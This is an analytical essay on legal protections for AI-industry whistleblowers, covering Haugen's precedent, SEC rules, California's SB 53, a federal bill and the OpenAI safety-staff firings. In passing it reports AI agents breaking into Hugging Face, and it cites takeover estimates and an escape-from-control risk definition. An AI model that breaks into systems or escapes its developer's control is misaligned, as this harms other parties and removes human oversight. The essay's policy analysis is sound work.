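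On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council alongside Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Council Speaker Julie Menin called them whistleblowers and invited others to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The headlines focused on Coxon's view that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

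Some of the testimony was more concrete. *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026) reports Coxon's claim that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Turner said he had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Internal records could settle both claims, so an insider who wanted to follow Haugen would do better to look for those records than to refine the estimate of how likely a takeover is.

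### AIWI's collection of cases

Advocates now present Haugen and the AI insiders as part of one tradition. In March 2026 AIWI published a collection of 22 cases that it developed with the nonprofit Blueprint for Free Speech. Six concern named people: Haugen, Kokotajlo with his fellow signatories, and insiders at Google, Microsoft and Tesla. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures about AI safety that reached the public through journalists. AIWI reports that all six named cases led to some change at the company.

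That finding is less encouraging for insiders than it seems. AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70 and worked from public sources, so it would have missed a complaint that a manager ignored and no journalist heard about. To calculate a success rate, it would need the outcomes of all the cases it left out and those it never knew about.

"Some form of change" is also a low standard. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and the company updated some safety features but never withdrew the product. Lukasz Krupski won two legal cases after reporting safety concerns at Tesla, received about £10,000 and remains unemployed. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate any of the accounts, and a change that followed a disclosure may have had other causes.

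AIWI's descriptions of those causes vary. In its announcement of the collection, AIWI says that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the European and British laws, a stronger claim than "fed into", the phrase it uses in its case study. It also says in the announcement that the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and later policy is unknown, but elsewhere it counts his case and Haugen's as the only two named cases that significantly influenced new legislation.

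Collections like this are better for learning how people come to disclose and what happens to them afterwards. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a separate set of cases this way, to help policymakers understand whistleblowers' motives and the process they go through.

Anonymous insiders also risk being identified. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. As The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* explains, the security team gives it a news article about the company's internal affairs, and it searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the same information. It then lists the files or channels that contained the information and who had access to them. The report relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI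 has caught anyone this way.

The method would work best on documents that few people can access. It would have done little to identify Haugen, because the research on teenagers was open to all staff. A leaked safety evaluation that only a dozen people had read would be much easier to trace, perhaps even without AI. Angwin, a journalist who interviewed Haugen's lawyer John Tye, already saw technology companies' heavy surveillance of their staff as a challenge for whistleblowers. A mutual colleague had put Haugen in touch with Tye, and she first called him on the encrypted app Signal.

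### Haugen's advice to AI employees

Haugen encourages the comparison with her own case. When *The Social Reckoning* opened, she told Fortune she hoped people at the leading AI companies would see themselves in the character based on her: "If they see something, feel like they can say something." In a radio interview the same week, she said helping whistleblowers was the best hope of reining in AI, according to KUAR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026).

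Unlike some AI critics, Haugen does not want a pause in development. "Slowing down just means whoever doesn't want to slow down wins," she says in Nolan (2026), *The Facebook whistleblower behind 'The Social Reckoning'*. She argues that nobody has ever enforced such a ban with proper checks. She wants the law to require independent audits across the industry, much as outside auditors can inspect a bank's books. Amodei had already proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and Altman had said that OpenAI would do the same, but a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement.

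Her two positions conflict somewhat. Auditors with a legal right to inspect AI companies could also check whether they were complying with a pause. That would answer part of her objection, but not her concern about companies in countries that refused to join.

Haugen also told Nolan that AI companies publish far more research on their products than Facebook ever did, but she doubts that the research reflects what happens inside the companies. Compulsory audits would address that doubt, because an auditor could compare published safety tests with the originals without an employee having to photograph a screen. Auditors would still miss things that nobody thought to show them, so they would need employees who felt safe enough to tell them where to look.

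## Which disclosures the law protects at an AI company

Contrary to the third premise, the law mostly would not protect an AI insider who did what Haugen did. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single whistleblower law. It has separate statutes, and none of those discussed below protects a disclosure to a newspaper.

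### Reports to the SEC

Haugen relied on the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation. Whistleblowers who win a case under it can get their jobs back, with double back pay and legal costs. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who complains to a manager and loses their job before reporting to the SEC has no claim under the act. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025.

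The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies, and of their contractors, who report shareholder fraud to a federal agency, to Congress or to their own superiors.

A separate SEC rule, 21F-17, forbids any action to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can break the rule even if its contract never stopped anyone from reporting.

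The law protects disclosures to the press much less than disclosures to regulators. Whistleblower lawyers told The Wall Street Journal in October 2021 that the SEC programme would help protect Haugen from claims over what she gave to regulators, but that going public exposed her to more legal risk. They were unsure whether the protection for speaking to Congress extended to former employees. Facebook had told the Senate that it would not retaliate over her testimony, but it had made no such promise about her disclosures to the newspaper.

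In 2011, the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media. The case involved two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

### Copying the documents

Haugen's files belonged to Facebook, and some probably contained trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from trade secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, as long as the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

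The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists. It also does not prevent a lawsuit for breach of contract or excuse someone who opened files without permission. A researcher who reports an experiment that is dangerous but legal cannot count on the immunity, because there is no suspected violation of the law.

Courts have been hard on bulk copying even when the report itself was legitimate. In another 2011 case, the same appeals court upheld a judgment against a General Dynamics employee who had copied about 11 gigabytes of company data to support a fraud claim. The judges did not decide whether to excuse an employee who took only relevant documents, but they refused to excuse copying on that scale. Haugen's tens of thousands of pages would have been hard to defend under that ruling, though a few slide decks and a set of minutes would have been easier.

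### How far securities law reaches the AI labs

Facebook was a listed company, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private in 2024, when the Right to Warn signatories wrote their letter. Anthropic had filed for an initial public offering by the start of June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). OpenAI decided in September to delay its own offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to listed companies.

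These differences matter most for Sarbanes-Oxley. The act applies to a company once the registration of its shares takes effect, not when it files for an offering. OpenAI's staff therefore lack the act's protection, which Google's staff have.

Dodd-Frank, Rule 21F-17 and the ban on securities fraud also apply to private companies. The SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos in 2018, although its shares had never traded publicly. But Haugen's method, comparing public statements with internal records, is harder to use against a private lab. Its investors are mostly large funds that can ask for information the public never sees, so a misleading blog post may not have misled them. If the lab filed to go public, insiders could check the formal statements in its prospectus.

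In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers filed an SEC complaint about the company's employment agreements, including its non-disparagement terms. A letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024) sets out the four defects they alleged:

- the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
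- employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential
- employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers

This complaint resembled the SEC's ordinary work more than most of Haugen's did. In 2023 the agency had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI had already dropped the non-disparagement terms, and it told senators on 31 July 2024 that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. The whistleblowers argued that the SEC should still act, to deter other AI companies. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

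### Dangers that break no law

All these protections require a suspected violation. The Right to Warn signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing alleged that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft eventually admitted this, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, but skipping an internal review was not obviously a crime.

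Bullock and Arnold describe a more serious hypothetical, in which a company finds that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. They consider it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal, and doubt that an employee fired for telling a government agency would have had any legal recourse in mid-2025. The law already protects federal employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, and gives similar protection to railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. Most private-sector workers lack such protection, though Sayidali and colleagues mention New York as an exception among the states.

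### SB 53 and the federal bill

Two measures address this gap. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), became law in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still a bill.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
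| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Recipients outside the company | The state attorney general or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement, the US Attorney General, and members or committees of Congress |
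| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or someone else working for the employer with power to investigate or act |
| Remedies | A lawsuit, with legal fees for an employee who wins | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a federal jury trial if it makes no decision in 180 days; reinstatement, double back pay, damages and costs |
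| Contracts | A developer may not make or enforce one that prevents a protected report | No contract can waive these rights or require arbitration first |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An engineer who foresaw the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an AI development platform, would have had to argue that the same weakness could lead to something far worse.

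*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes the definition of a covered employee, which is also narrow. It would probably include a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may not include Coxon, who worked on pretraining.

But SB 53 also creates a legal theory close to Haugen's that does not depend on investors having been misled. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. A safety researcher whose company shortened its tests in breach of that framework could therefore report a violation of law without having to prove that a disaster was likely. Other employees could probably report the same breach under California's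 general whistleblower statute, which covers violations of any state or federal law.

The act's internal reporting rules may also produce useful evidence. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation, and must send officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These summaries will make it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't informed.

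The federal bill is broader because it covers contractors and former staff and sets no minimum number of casualties. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists its referral to a Senate committee that day as its last action. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. They add that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. The standalone bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

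### Proposals to widen the bill, and objections

AIWI supports the bill but wants to amend it. Its main objection, in the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". No other federal whistleblower law uses this phrase, which would let an employer argue that even a superficial response was appropriate.

The problem may be smaller than AIWI suggests, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that a violation has occurred, even if they are wrong. But it is serious for an employee who discovers a danger and goes straight to the government, because the company can hardly have failed to respond before it has had a chance to.

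AIWI also wants the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, which would include SB 53, and to protect evaluators who test a lab's models but are not its employees or contractors. Other proposals address what a whistleblower can lose. Courts have not settled whether double back pay includes unvested equity, which matters a lot at a company like Anthropic, where equity makes up 44–57% of engineers' pay by self-reported figures. An employee on a work visa could lose both the job and the right to stay in the country.

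The bill already voids contracts that waive its protections, but an employee who doesn't know that may stay silent. AIWI proposes adding a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17, which would make it an offence merely to impose such a contract. It also proposes fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, and presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

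Someone who expected to lose their job could use that presumption to gain some leverage by filing a weak report first, though the employer could still show that it had other reasons for the dismissal. Without a presumption, retaliation is difficult to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case of a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

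AIWI's most ambitious proposal would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. AIWI itself says this would be unprecedented in the United States. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees hand important technical secrets to competitors. They note that the current bill avoids this by protecting only reports to officials or within the company, and that it would probably not cover fears of highly speculative harms, "for better or worse".

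Public disclosure also poses a security risk. AIWI would exclude classified information, but a private lab's description of its own security holes is usually not classified, and publishing it could help someone steal a model. An exception for details that would make theft or attack easier would address most of this risk. Baseless claims are less of a worry because the reasonable belief requirement already excludes them.

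### Protection in the European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, and the European AI Office runs a channel for them. The directive also protects people who go public if they reported through official channels and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

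The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports about breaches of the law, so it may not cover a report about a danger that the AI Act does not regulate. An employee in San Francisco would also have trouble using it against an American employer. It is more useful to staff in the labs' European offices.

### A Haugen-style leak to a newspaper

If an OpenAI safety researcher gave a newspaper thousands of copied pages showing that the company cut its tests short, SB 53 would not protect the leak, and neither would the federal bill if Congress passed it. The trade secret immunity would not apply, and OpenAI could fire the researcher and sue for breach of contract.

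Also reporting the same facts to the SEC would only partly protect the researcher. The company could not lawfully punish the researcher for the report, but it could claim to be punishing the leak, and a court would have to decide which was the real reason. Haugen did both, and Facebook could have made the same argument if it had sued her.

It is safer for a researcher to take a few relevant documents to a lawyer, and then to the California attorney general or a federal agency. Publicity may still follow, as it did with Haugen's SEC complaints, but the researcher would not control whether or when, and would give up going directly to the press, the approach that served Haugen best.

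### The firings at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports suggested that some material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

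OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

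Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She also said she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

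Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three fired researchers said in a joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

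Koch runs AIWI and wrote the article with Turner and another advocate, so the article is not a neutral source. But OpenAI has published no evidence for its version of events, and outsiders cannot tell which policies the three broke or whether the company enforces them equally.

Whistleblower laws may not do much to protect employees who disclose to METR, even if their accounts are accurate. METR is not a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a committee of Congress. It also doesn't qualify as an internal recipient under SB 53, because its staff are neither the employee's superiors nor fellow covered employees.

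Korbak would have a slightly stronger argument under the federal bill, which would protect reports to an individual "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate. He could say that this describes someone OpenAI asked to examine its own incident. OpenAI could answer that METR was independent, which was why OpenAI involved it. But the bill was not law when OpenAI fired him.

What they told METR also matters, since answering an investigator's routine questions differs from reporting a danger or a violation. The three would have a better claim if they had earlier told a superior that OpenAI was breaking SB 53 or its published safety framework. California's general statute now presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though OpenAI could try to rebut that with evidence of how the three handled information.

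AIWI's amendment on evaluators would protect METR's own staff if they reported a lab to the authorities, but it would still not protect the lab's employees if they disclosed information to METR. Someone in Korbak's position, whose employer had told him to talk to the evaluator, would have to rely on AIWI's separate proposal for public disclosure and show that official channels had failed or that the danger was imminent.
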